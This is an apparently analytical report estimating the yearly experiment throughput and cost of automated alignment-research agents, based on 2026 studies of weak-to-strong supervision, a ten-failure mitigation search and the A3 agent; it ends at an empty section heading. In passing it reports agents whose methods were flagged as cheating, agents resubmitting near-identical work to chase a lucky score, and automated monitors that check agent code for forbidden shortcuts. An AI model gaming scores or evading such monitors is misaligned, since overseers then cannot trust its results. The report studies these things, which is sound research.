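# How many experiments automated alignment research could run in a year

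## What counts as an experiment, and how a yearly total is calculated

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. A researcher picks a failure, such as sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever its user believes), changes how a model is trained, and measures whether the failure shrinks. Until recently, people did all of this work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic, that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. They built an automated alignment researcher (AAR) to fill the gap. An AAR is an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the output. It proposes an alignment method, runs the experiment, reads the result and tries again.

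In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one failure. Each agent reads a survey of earlier papers and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up the top one as a short paper without results. A second model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trains the target, a small open model, for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program scores the trained model, and the score and code go up on a shared forum. The agent then starts again in a fresh session with only a memory file of its past attempts, and repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours.

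The number of such cycles that fit into a year determines what share of the possible methods anyone tries. Even a narrow job has many possible methods. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to turn a raw language model into a general assistant (ordinary capability training, not alignment) and offered them 447 datasets. The agents looked at 43 and used 27, and datasets were only one of the choices they had.

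Producing more methods also creates more work for people. The agents of Chen and colleagues produce far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so each method comes with a short paper. If a system produced 15,000 methods a year and a person spent 15 minutes on each paper, the reading alone would take 3,750 hours, or about two full-time jobs (own arithmetic, on invented figures). The winner's score also depends more on luck when there are more results to choose from. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own winners, each the best of roughly 150.

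### Four units that reports mix up

Suppose an agent thinks of a way to train a small model to be more honest. It trains the model 16 times, each with a different random seed (a seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training data), and scores the results on four benchmarks, which are fixed tests. How many experiments is that?

| Unit | Definition | Count in the example |
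|---|---|---|
| Method variant | One version of a training method, submitted for a score | 1 |
| Training run | One execution of a program that changes a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour | 16 |
| Evaluation run | One scoring of a model on one benchmark or audit, with no change to its weights | Up to 64 |
| Distinct experiment | An experiment that tests something its predecessors did not | 1 or 0 |

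The figure of 64 is a maximum because the agent doesn't have to score every copy. It could pool the predictions of all 16 trained models and score only the pooled answer, which takes four evaluation runs. One of the best methods in Wen and colleagues' project pooled 16 seeds this way. The count in the last row depends on what the agent has already tried. If it had tried the same method an hour earlier with a slightly different setting, the new variant would add nothing to the count of distinct experiments, and someone has to judge how different a variant must be to count.

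Published totals mix these units. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image-recognition network over ten weeks. That project can be counted as about 150 submitted jobs, about 130 training runs that lasted at least five minutes, or about 100 hypotheses. The counts for the campaign of Zhou and colleagues vary more, from 174 to 1,530. Their agents submitted 500 jobs and had 174 saved models scored. They also requested 255 full evaluations, each covering six benchmarks, which makes 1,530 evaluation runs by the definition above (own arithmetic).

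Other reports use "experiment" for something much bigger. *Camyla* (2026), a system for research on medical image analysis, ran 62 experiments that averaged 88.1 GPU-hours each. Each experiment covered every proposal the system tried on a dataset before it beat the baseline or ran out of budget. A method in Chen and colleagues' study gets half a GPU-hour of training, so adding the two kinds of experiment together would be meaningless.

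The method variant is the best unit for most comparisons, because each variant tests one idea. Training runs are a worse measure than they seem, because a wasteful agent does more of them. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers (procedures for adjusting a model's weights) to adopt, and gave it simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs. The agent completed all 50 available runs in 19 hours. With careful scheduling, it could have reached the same answer in 4 hours from ten full runs and the opening minutes of eight others.

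### The two formulas

A yearly total has two ceilings. The first comes from time:

*experiments per year = agents × experiments per agent-hour × hours in use*

An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. The second ceiling comes from money:

*experiments per year = yearly budget ÷ full cost of one experiment*

The full cost includes the agent's tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which providers charge for), the GPU time for training, and the evaluation. The feasible total is the smaller of the two results. Both formulas must use the same unit, so a rate measured in method variants must be paired with a cost per method variant.

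The number of experiments per agent-hour depends mostly on how long the agent waits for jobs to finish, not on how fast it thinks. Zhou and colleagues' agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and under 4% reasoning. Shorter training runs or more GPUs would have raised their rate, but a faster model would hardly have changed it.

A cost estimate can also mislead if it counts only tokens, which are easy to price but usually a small part of the total. In the optimizer example, the agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time it held cost about $520. Agent inference made up 9% of the cost of Zhou and colleagues' campaign. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which describes a system that ran four deep-learning projects for more than 30 days, reports an average language-model cost of $0.08 per 24 hours, excluding the four GPU servers used for training. Tokens can be a larger share of the cost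 when the model is expensive. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the agent, some of Pakhomov and colleagues' runs cost more than $180 in tokens.

In an invented example, a laboratory runs 10 agents for 6,000 hours a year, and each agent finishes one method variant every two hours. The time formula gives 10 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 30,000 variants. Each variant costs $40, made up of $10 for tokens, $10 for one training run and $20 for four benchmarks at $5 each. With a budget of $600,000, the money formula gives 15,000 variants, so the laboratory can afford to keep its agents busy for only half of the planned hours. If it had counted only tokens, it would have expected to afford 60,000 variants. At a budget of $1.2 million, both formulas give 30,000, and more money doesn't raise the total unless the laboratory adds agents or speeds up the cycle.

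Suppose the same laboratory, still with $600,000, trains every variant with 16 seeds and scores each copy on all four benchmarks. The seeds train in parallel, so the time ceiling does not change.

| Yearly result on $600,000 (invented) | One seed per variant | 16 seeds per variant |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of one variant | $40 | $490 |
| Method variants | 15,000 | About 1,220 |
| Training runs | 15,000 | About 19,600 |
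| Evaluation runs | 60,000 | About 78,400 |

The laboratory now tests less than a tenth as many ideas, and its counts of training and evaluation runs have gone up. (It may still be the better plan, since 16 seeds give a much steadier reading of each idea.)

The formulas can be applied to the campaign by Zhou and colleagues, in which four agents produced 174 scored models over 104 hours. That is 0.42 scored models per agent-hour, over 416 agent-hours. The campaign cost about $11,800, or $68 per scored model. Running the same team for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce about 14,700 scored models and cost just under $1 million. A budget of $500,000 would limit the total to about 7,400. These rates and totals are this report's calculations, and the yearly ones assume that pace and prices hold for twelve months.

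### Annualising and why it overstates

Annualising scales the number of experiments in a short run up to a full year of 8,760 hours, assuming the pace stays the same. The count from a 104-hour campaign, for example, is multiplied by about 84. This lets readers compare a two-day study with a ten-week one, but the result is nearly always higher than the number the same team would really complete in a year.

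A yearly total calculated from the length of a typical run can be far too high, most obviously because it ignores idle time. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran one experiment at a time, and its median training run took about 2.5 hours. Back-to-back runs of that length would give about 3,500 a year, but the project's actual pace of 130 runs in ten weeks gives about 680 (own arithmetic in both cases). Idle time doesn't account for all of this fivefold difference, since a few runs lasted for days.

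A rate measured over a whole campaign is safer because it includes the pauses within the campaign, which can be long. Across the nine tasks studied by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents used 52% of their GPU time for work that the answer needed and 22% for work that it did not need, and left 26% idle. The tasks were chosen because they provoke waste, so these figures are not estimates for research in general. At least some of the waste is also avoidable, since a program that planned and scheduled the jobs removed over 80% of the extra time. A campaign average still excludes the time between campaigns, when people choose the next problem, prepare its data and repair the machines.

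A count of submitted jobs includes those that failed. The failure rate varies a good deal. Zhou and colleagues had 26 of 500 jobs fail (5.2%), while *Deep Researcher Agent* reports an 18% failure rate for its dry runs, which are short trials before the real training.

A yearly total is most misleading when a problem has little room left for improvement. Of the first six hypotheses that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried, four helped, by an average of 5.71 percentage points of accuracy. In a later stretch of 29 hypotheses, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points, and progress picked up only after the agent's human supervisors gave it access to the research literature and permission to change more of the code. Zhou and colleagues' four agents raised their model's score from 16 to 60 within the first day, then added about seven points over the next three days. In a week-long run on a larger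 model by Chen and colleagues, the best method arrived 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. In all of these cases the agents kept running experiments at the same rate, so a yearly total would not show that there was less and less to learn from each one.

An annualised total assumes a steady supply of new problems. At 48 hours per problem, one team of five agents would use up about 182 a year. Chen and colleagues gave each alignment failure three to five benchmarks for hill-climbing (repeatedly changing a method and keeping what raises the score) and kept one more hidden from the agents. At that ratio, 182 problems would need about 730 to 1,100 benchmarks (own arithmetic). People vetted each benchmark by hand, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before admitting it. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from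 proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. One team of agents running for a full year would be enough to cause that shift.

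## Nine Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues published their automated alignment researcher in April 2026. They reported its hours, cost and best score, but not how many experiments it ran, so any estimate of its throughput has to start from the hours, the cost and the methods the agents produced.

### The problem and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Nobody can test this situation directly yet, so the paper replaces the person with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the large model learns from those labels alone. The large model might just copy the mistakes, but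 it has often picked up the relevant knowledge in its original training, and imperfect labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out.

The score needs three accuracy measurements on the same test:

- **Weak:** the small model, after training on correct labels.
- **Student:** the large model, after training on the small model's labels.
- **Ceiling:** the large model, after training on correct labels.

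Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between weak and ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the formula, which in these terms is:

*PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)*

In an example with invented accuracies, the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and a student at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than the small model has a negative PGR.

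In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that favoured confident predictions. The results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues gave their agents a reward-modelling task.

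### The set-up

The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair partly because each fine-tuning run (further training of an already trained model) took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chat responses.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each worked in an isolated sandbox with ready-made code for training models. They posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The sandboxes held no correct labels. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions for the test questions to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

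Each agent also started with a short, vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary of the project, mentions one agent that began with interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) and another with reweighting the training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third direction, which was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, a method that tries to draw out a model's knowledge without labels. A second team of nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and made slower progress.

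### The result and its cost

The team with assigned directions reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. Two of the paper's authors had reached 0.23 after seven days of manual tuning. The nine agents worked for 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in tokens and computing, or about $22 per agent-hour. Running all nine for five full days would have taken 1,080 agent-hours, so they were active about three-quarters of the time (own arithmetic). Some agents stopped before others, which probably explains part of the difference.

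The 0.97 is somewhat inflated, because the agents could check any number of attempts against the same test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on tasks that weren't used in the search, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which Anthropic says is double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse on code.

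Anthropic also notes that the problem suits automation unusually well because it has a single objective score. The rate of work here is therefore a poor guide to the rate on alignment questions that nobody knows how to score.

### How many experiments this involved

Wen and colleagues released their code but give no total for ideas, submissions or training runs. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a short summary of the release, lists datasets, baseline methods and a leaderboard, but no log of the original runs.

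As a rough estimate, 800 agent-hours would allow 400 training runs if every agent trained without pause, one run at a time, and every run took the full two hours (own arithmetic).

The true number could be lower because the agents also had to read, write code and study their results. If a model was training only half the time, the total would be 200. The reduction may well be smaller, since Zhou and colleagues' agents spent most of their time waiting for jobs.

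There are better reasons to think that the true number is higher. Two hours is the maximum length of a run, and some methods trained on only half of the data. Agents could also have trained several models at once, and the total cost suggests that they did. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the token cost of one agent at roughly $4 an hour, so 800 agent-hours would cost $3,200. One GPU per agent, at an assumed rent of $3 an hour, would add $2,400. The total of $5,600 is less than a third of the $18,000 that Wen and colleagues spent. Either their agents used far more tokens per hour, which is possible since they ran a different model and worked more freely, or each agent had several GPUs. If tokens cost $3,200 and the other $14,800 went on GPUs, it bought about 4,900 GPU-hours, enough for roughly 2,500 two-hour runs (own arithmetic).

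This evidence is consistent with 200 to 2,500 training runs by the nine agents behind the headline result, and the total seems more likely to be above 400 than below it. These figures exclude the second team's runs and the many development runs.

The number of submissions is even harder to estimate. A submission didn't need a new training run, since an agent could train one model, change a few of its predictions and submit again. The best outside comparison comes from Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar groups of agents. Arcadia's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs in which four to six Claude agents produced a couple of hundred scored submissions in about 16 hours. That is two or three per agent-hour, which over 800 agent-hours would give about 1,700 to 2,500 submissions (own arithmetic, taking "a couple of hundred" as 200). The comparison is loose because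 Arcadia's tasks were different and some of its agents resubmitted nearly identical work in the hope of a lucky score.

### Training runs and methods

Wen and colleagues published outlines of five methods that their agents found, and these show how many training runs a single method can take. The counts below are inferred from those outlines, cover only the final version of each method, and treat continued training of the same copy as one run.

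| Method | PGR | How it trains the student | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy Refinement | 0.93 | Trains 16 copies with different random seeds and pools their predictions | 16 |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Corrects the weak labels, trains a student, uses it to correct the labels again, and retrains | 2 |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Trains once on the half of the data whose labels look most reliable | 1 |
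| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the examples the teacher is surest about, then continues on all the data | 1 |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trains two models to improve the labels, one to find which examples are learnable, and a final student | 4 |

These five method variants took 24 training runs, 16 of them for the first method. If each seed needed the full two hours on a single GPU, that method would occupy an agent for 32 hours. The 400 runs calculated above would be enough to test 400 methods like Overlap Density, which took one run, but only 25 like the first.

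Some of the agents' training runs didn't test new ideas. The agents ran extensive ablation studies, in which they removed one component of a method to see whether the score dropped. When a run failed, an agent could also read the training logs, correct a setting and run the same idea again. Both are good research practice, but they make the number of training runs larger than the number of distinct experiments.

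At 800 agent-hours every five days, the team would work 58,400 agent-hours in a year and cost about $1.3 million. At the estimated 400 training runs per five days, it would complete about 29,000 runs. That could mean 29,000 method variants if each needs one run, or about 1,800 if each needs 16. These yearly figures are this report's own calculations, and they hold only if the pace and prices stay the same and a new problem is always ready.

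### Cheap preliminary tests

During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving the agents a fixed workflow in which they proposed ideas, planned, wrote the code, ran a brief check that it worked, trained in full, analysed the results, and repeated. The agents did better without one. The fixed sequence made them run full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Agents free to choose their own steps first tested the assumption with a quick experiment that needed little compute, and ran full training only if it held.

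Overlap Density shows what such a test might look like. The method assumes that the student's internal representation of an example helps to reveal whether the teacher's label is reliable. An agent could check this by extracting those representations once and fitting a simple statistical model to them, which takes far less computing than fine-tuning the student. (This is an illustration. Wen and colleagues don't describe the tests that led to this method.)

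The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the agents' scores then improved much more slowly. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents committed to the list kept spending computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad signs. Wen and colleagues drew these lessons from patterns in their development logs and did not validate them at full scale, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

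Quick preliminary tests make yearly experiment totals harder to interpret. Suppose there are 20 ideas to examine, and fully training each one takes two hours. An agent on a fixed workflow trains all 20 and produces 20 scored variants in 40 hours. An agent that can choose its own workflow tests each idea for 15 minutes and trains only the five that pass, which takes 15 hours in total. It has examined the same 20 ideas in less than half the time but produced only five scored variants. In 40 hours it could examine about 53 ideas and train about 13 (own arithmetic, on invented figures).

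If a preliminary test changes no weights and the agent submits no score, it is neither a training run nor an evaluation run, although it can still be a distinct experiment if it tests something new. Published counts from agents that work freely will therefore miss some ideas that the agents tested and rejected. Chen and colleagues could report a clear total of 1,601 methods partly because their agents follow a fixed cycle in which each proposal gets one score.

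### The attempted transfer to Claude Sonnet 4

The 4-billion-parameter student is much smaller than commercial models. To test whether the agents' ideas would carry over to a commercial model, Wen and colleagues applied one of them to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

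Accounts of this test differ on which method failed. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' "most effective method", and Clark and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeat this. The technical write-up says it was EM Posterior, one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78. If the write-up is right, nobody has reported a production-model test of the method that scored 0.97.

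Before any training, EM Posterior asks the large model which of two responses is better and measures how strongly it prefers one. The method uses these preferences to decide which of the teacher's labels to treat as unreliable. On Anthropic's production data, the preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the model poorly. They had it answer with a single letter, A or B, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full response.

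That explanation is plausible but untested, and one failed idea is weak evidence about the rest. The researchers also accept a broader explanation, that their agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular models and data they are working with. The maths and coding results fit this, since the method that failed on code relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker there.

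Failures on small models may not carry over to larger ones either. Ideas that used reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in-context learning (putting examples in the prompt) mostly failed on the 4-billion-parameter student, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. A laboratory that ran thousands of these experiments a year would still have to repeat some of them at full size, including some that had failed.

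## The search for fixes to ten alignment failures in small models

Chen and colleagues published the number of experiments their agents ran for each of ten alignment failures. Wen and colleagues never published a count, so the rate of work is much easier to measure in Chen and colleagues' study. The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It later took the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, but the agents and experiments are the same.

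### One cycle of the search

Before the search begins, four "librarian" agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 read earlier work. They divide the reading into four areas: safety training in general, methods for the failure being studied, its causes and how people measure it, and recent work in neighbouring areas. They describe each method in a shared survey, with the steps and settings needed to repeat it. The five research agents can consult the survey and add to it throughout the search.

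Each research agent starts with a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks and gives the target model's current score on each. The agents never see the test questions.

The short paper for each method must cite at least five earlier works and describe the training objective, data and settings. In one paper on sycophancy, the agent proposed asking the target model a question, challenging its answer with a scripted rebuttal, and training it to prefer replies that keep the first answer over replies that give in. The software freezes the paper before training starts, so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result.

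Two automated monitors review the proposal. One reads the code and enforces three rules: no training data from the agent or any other frontier model, no benchmark data, and no use of a larger model to generate data. The other compares the code with the paper, and rejects the method if the two differ in substance or the paper omits something needed to reproduce the run. Approval covers only the exact code the monitors read, so an agent that edits it has to apply again.

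Training is limited to about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. This limit affects what the agents try as well as how fast they work. Only 2 of 1,601 methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the short training time.

After training, the evaluator calculates for each benchmark how much of the headroom (the distance between the old score and a perfect score of 1) the method has closed:

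*share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)*

On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the target model started at 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.70 (an invented result) would close 29% of the headroom. The evaluator combines the three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 64% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 8% on a third, the average is 45% but the geometric mean is 32%. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

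The evaluator also tests general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, and disqualifies methods that do clear damage. This check is fairly loose because each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so a method can lose roughly 11 points before the evaluator rejects it. All ten of the best methods made their target model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

It is unclear how much the agents gain from seeing one another's scores and code on the forum. In a side test on sycophancy, a team without the forum closed 17.1% of the headroom with its first 150 methods, compared with 23.3% for a normal team. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeats of the same set-up differed by more than these two teams did.

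### Methods tried on each failure

The targets were five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues matched each failure with the model that had the most room to improve on it, so the gains below might be smaller on other models. The counts of methods tried come from their plots of the ten searches, and the next column gives the counts from their later breakdown of the methods by type.

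| Failure | What the target model does wrong | Methods tried | Methods in the breakdown | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 163 | 162 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 149 | 79% |
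| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 152 | 150 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 169 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 125 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 200 | 40% |
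| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 177 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 221 | 216 | 26% |
| **Total** | | **1,660** | **1,601** | |

Chen and colleagues give a total of 1,601 methods, but the plots show scores for 1,660, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Of the 59 missing methods, 37 are for power seeking. The total of 1,601 includes the 39 methods that the researchers flagged as cheating, so cheating doesn't explain the gap. That total is a count of short papers and agent logs, so the most likely explanation is that some methods lacked a usable record. The gap is under 4% and makes little difference to the rate. The calculations below use 1,660 because each of those methods has a score.

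Trying more methods did not mean a better result. The reward-hacking team closed 96% of the headroom after trying 44 methods, and the sycophancy team closed 26% after trying 221. Part of the difference comes from scoring by geometric mean, which one low benchmark result can pull down sharply. The best sycophancy method closed 68% and 33% of the headroom on two of its three benchmarks, which implies less than 10% on the third (own arithmetic).

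The range of methods agents may use can also matter more than how many they try. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with agents that could build any training data but could only use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These agents proposed more methods than the normal team but closed only 4.5% of the headroom. Allowing one more kind of training objective raised the figure to 18.7%. The researchers tested this on one failure and one model, with one run for each version.

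The gains carried over to tests the agents had not worked on. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers also tested selected methods with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model audits another through multi-turn conversations. These methods made the target model safer on almost every failure, at nearly every conversation length, and the gains also held on somewhat larger models.

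The later part of a search may add little to real safety, though. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winner lowered it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods on each of these two failures, too few to show whether safety gains really level off as a search continues. If they do, a team could stop each search much earlier, and a year's work would cover more failures with the same number of methods.

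Cutting the search to one benchmark would also save time and raise the yearly count of methods, but it would probably produce worse fixes. One team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its headroom. The team's winning method scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two other benchmarks, although it did well on a test of agents that use tools. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods barely changed the model's scores on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

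### The rate and cost of a method

Ten searches, each run by five agents for up to 48 hours, come to at most 2,400 agent-hours. At that maximum, the 1,660 methods tried work out to about 0.7 per agent-hour, or one per agent every 87 minutes. At the same pace, one five-agent team working all year would put in 43,800 agent-hours and try about 30,000 methods, assuming it had a fresh failure to work on every two days (own arithmetic).

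The agents probably worked faster than 0.7 methods per agent-hour, since a search could end before 48 hours if its scores stopped improving. Chen and colleagues plot each team's progress against its active hours, leaving out idle periods and outages. On these plots, the searches on power seeking and reward hacking took roughly 10 to 20 hours each, and all ten searches together took somewhere between 225 and 400 hours. That would mean 0.8 to 1.5 methods per agent-hour (own arithmetic, from rough readings of the axes). The top of this range is doubtful, because a method every 40 minutes would leave only 10 minutes for everything besides a full training run. The lower figure of 0.7 is safer to annualise.

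Each method took about one training run, so the searches took about 1,660 training runs. The evaluator scored every model on three to five safety benchmarks and three capability tests, which adds roughly 10,000 to 13,000 evaluation runs (own arithmetic).

An agent costs about $6 per method, at roughly $4 an hour for inference (paid calls to the language model). GPU time costs extra. Each benchmark had to finish within roughly 30 minutes, but Chen and colleagues don't say how long a full evaluation took. The low estimate below assumes half a GPU-hour for all the benchmarks together, and the high estimate assumes half a GPU-hour for each of five benchmarks. Both assume that a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

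| Cost of one method (own arithmetic) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inference, 1.45 hours at $4 | $5.80 | $5.80 |
| Training, 0.5 GPU-hours | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Evaluation, 0.5 to 2.5 GPU-hours | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| **Total** | **$8.80** | **$14.80** |

If each agent instead had its own GPU for the whole cycle, and the evaluator used the same GPU, a method would cost about $10. At the prices in the table, an average search of 166 methods would cost about $1,500 to $2,500, and a team's yearly output of 30,000 methods would cost about $270,000 to $450,000. That is $6 to $10 per agent-hour, well below the $22 that Wen and colleagues spent.

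These estimates may leave out a good deal of inference. Neither the main text nor the appendices specify whether the $4 includes the two monitors that review every proposal, the librarians, or the language models that grade answers on some benchmarks. After each search, another model reads every agent's log for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 rechecks any log it flags. If all these calls cost as much as the agents, a method would cost about $15 to $21.

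### Runs that the total leaves out

The ten searches were a small part of the whole study. Chen and colleagues also launched 60 runs, each a full search by a team of agents. In 30 of them the team started from an idea written by a human researcher, and in the other 30 the agents chose their own direction. Starting from a human-written idea made no measurable difference to how well the teams performed.

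The total of 1,601 does not seem to include these runs. Chen and colleagues describe it as covering "all runs", but in the breakdown by failure, no count is higher than the number of methods in the corresponding main search. Some of the 60 runs may not be additional, because the researchers describe only the 30 guided runs as fresh. The other 30 could include the main searches on the same seven failures, which would leave 53 additional runs.

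Several smaller tests added more:

| Purpose | Additional runs | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a human-written idea | 30 | Plotted up to about 150 per run |
| Choose a direction freely, for comparison | 23 to 30 | Plotted up to about 150 per run |
| Give jailbreak teams no human idea, one, or five | 7 to 21 | No total given |
| Accept only proposals that a model judges to be novel | 2 | No total given |
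| Work on a single benchmark | 4 | 453 scored in three of the runs |
| Restrict the training objective or the data | 3 | At least 150 proposed per run |
| Remove the forum, the web or the survey | 3 | At least 150 scored per run |

The jailbreak row has a wide range because 14 of its 21 runs closely match runs in the two rows above it and may be the same runs. The study involved 72 to 93 runs beyond the ten main searches (own arithmetic). If each of the 53 to 60 comparison runs tried 150 methods, those runs tried about 8,000 to 9,000 methods in total. Adding the main searches and the smaller tests that have published counts gives roughly 11,000 to 12,000 methods on small models. At $8.80 to $14.80 each, they would have cost between about $100,000 and $180,000. Some runs may have stopped before 150 methods, which would lower both the number of methods and the cost.

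A project by three authors may therefore have tested about a third as many methods as one team could try in a year of continuous work. Most of its tests checked how well the agents work, for instance by repeating a search with one condition changed. A laboratory that only wanted fixes for its models could skip many of these tests.

The single-benchmark runs also show how much the count depends on whether it includes every proposed method or only those that were scored. In the three jailbreak runs, the agents proposed 1,188 methods, but only 453 (38%) were trained and scored. Chen and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest. If the main searches lost proposals at a similar rate, the agents drafted well over 4,000 to get 1,660 scored methods (own arithmetic). The yearly figure of 30,000 counts only scored methods, and the figure for proposals would be much higher.

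### A3, an earlier agent for safety fine-tuning

In March 2026, a few months before the ten-failure study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fixes safety failures by a narrower kind of search. The agent mainly uses supervised fine-tuning and looks for the best data and settings. It also has two lighter options that change the prompt instead of the model's weights, but these worked less well in the experiments. The experiments covered sycophancy, political bias and "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple jailbreak techniques in one request. The main target was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

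A3 starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent forms a hypothesis about what kind of request triggers the failure, then generates harmful requests of that kind along with harmless ones that look similar. It checks how often the target model fails, and forms new hypotheses by changing earlier ones slightly. The agent ran 10 rounds per failure, with five or six hypotheses per round and 40 requests per hypothesis, for a total of about 2,000 to 2,400 requests per failure (own arithmetic).

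The agent then divides the hypotheses between training and testing, and sets aside some unusual ones as a harder test. Another agent fine-tunes the target model, reads the results, and adjusts settings such as the learning rate and the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary training examples. The aim is to bring the failure rate below 5% without making the model refuse harmless requests or lose general ability.

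Zhang and colleagues report 30 rounds of these adjustments. If each round trains one model and all three failures had 30 rounds, A3 did 90 training runs on the Qwen model (own arithmetic). The ten-failure study averaged 166 methods per failure. Zhang and colleagues give no running time or cost, so a yearly rate can't be calculated from their project.

The two counts also measure different things. A3's 30 rounds all used the same training method with different settings and data, whereas the later agents could change the method itself. Under a strict definition of a distinct experiment, most of A3's rounds might count as variations on one experiment.

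The narrower search still reduced the Qwen model's failure rate on an outside sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42%, with no significant loss on two tests of general ability. On A3's own harder sycophancy test, the failure rate was 5.3%, just above the target.

A3 was less successful with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, which quickly lost general ability during fine-tuning. Settings that had worked for Qwen cut the Llama model's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent had to use ordinary examples for 85% of the training data, and sycophancy fell by just over 2 percentage points. A laboratory fixing the same failure in several models would probably have to repeat the search for each one, which would add many training runs to its yearly total but produce few new ideas.

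A3 writes its own tests, which is an advantage for a system that runs all year. The later agents need people to find and check several benchmarks for every failure, while A3 needs only one example of the behaviour. But the same system produces the training data and most of the tests, so a gap in its hypotheses could affect both. Zhang and colleagues checked the results for sycophancy and political bias against outside benchmarks, but report no such check for nesting jailbreaks.

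## Experiments on larger models and on a Claude checkpoint

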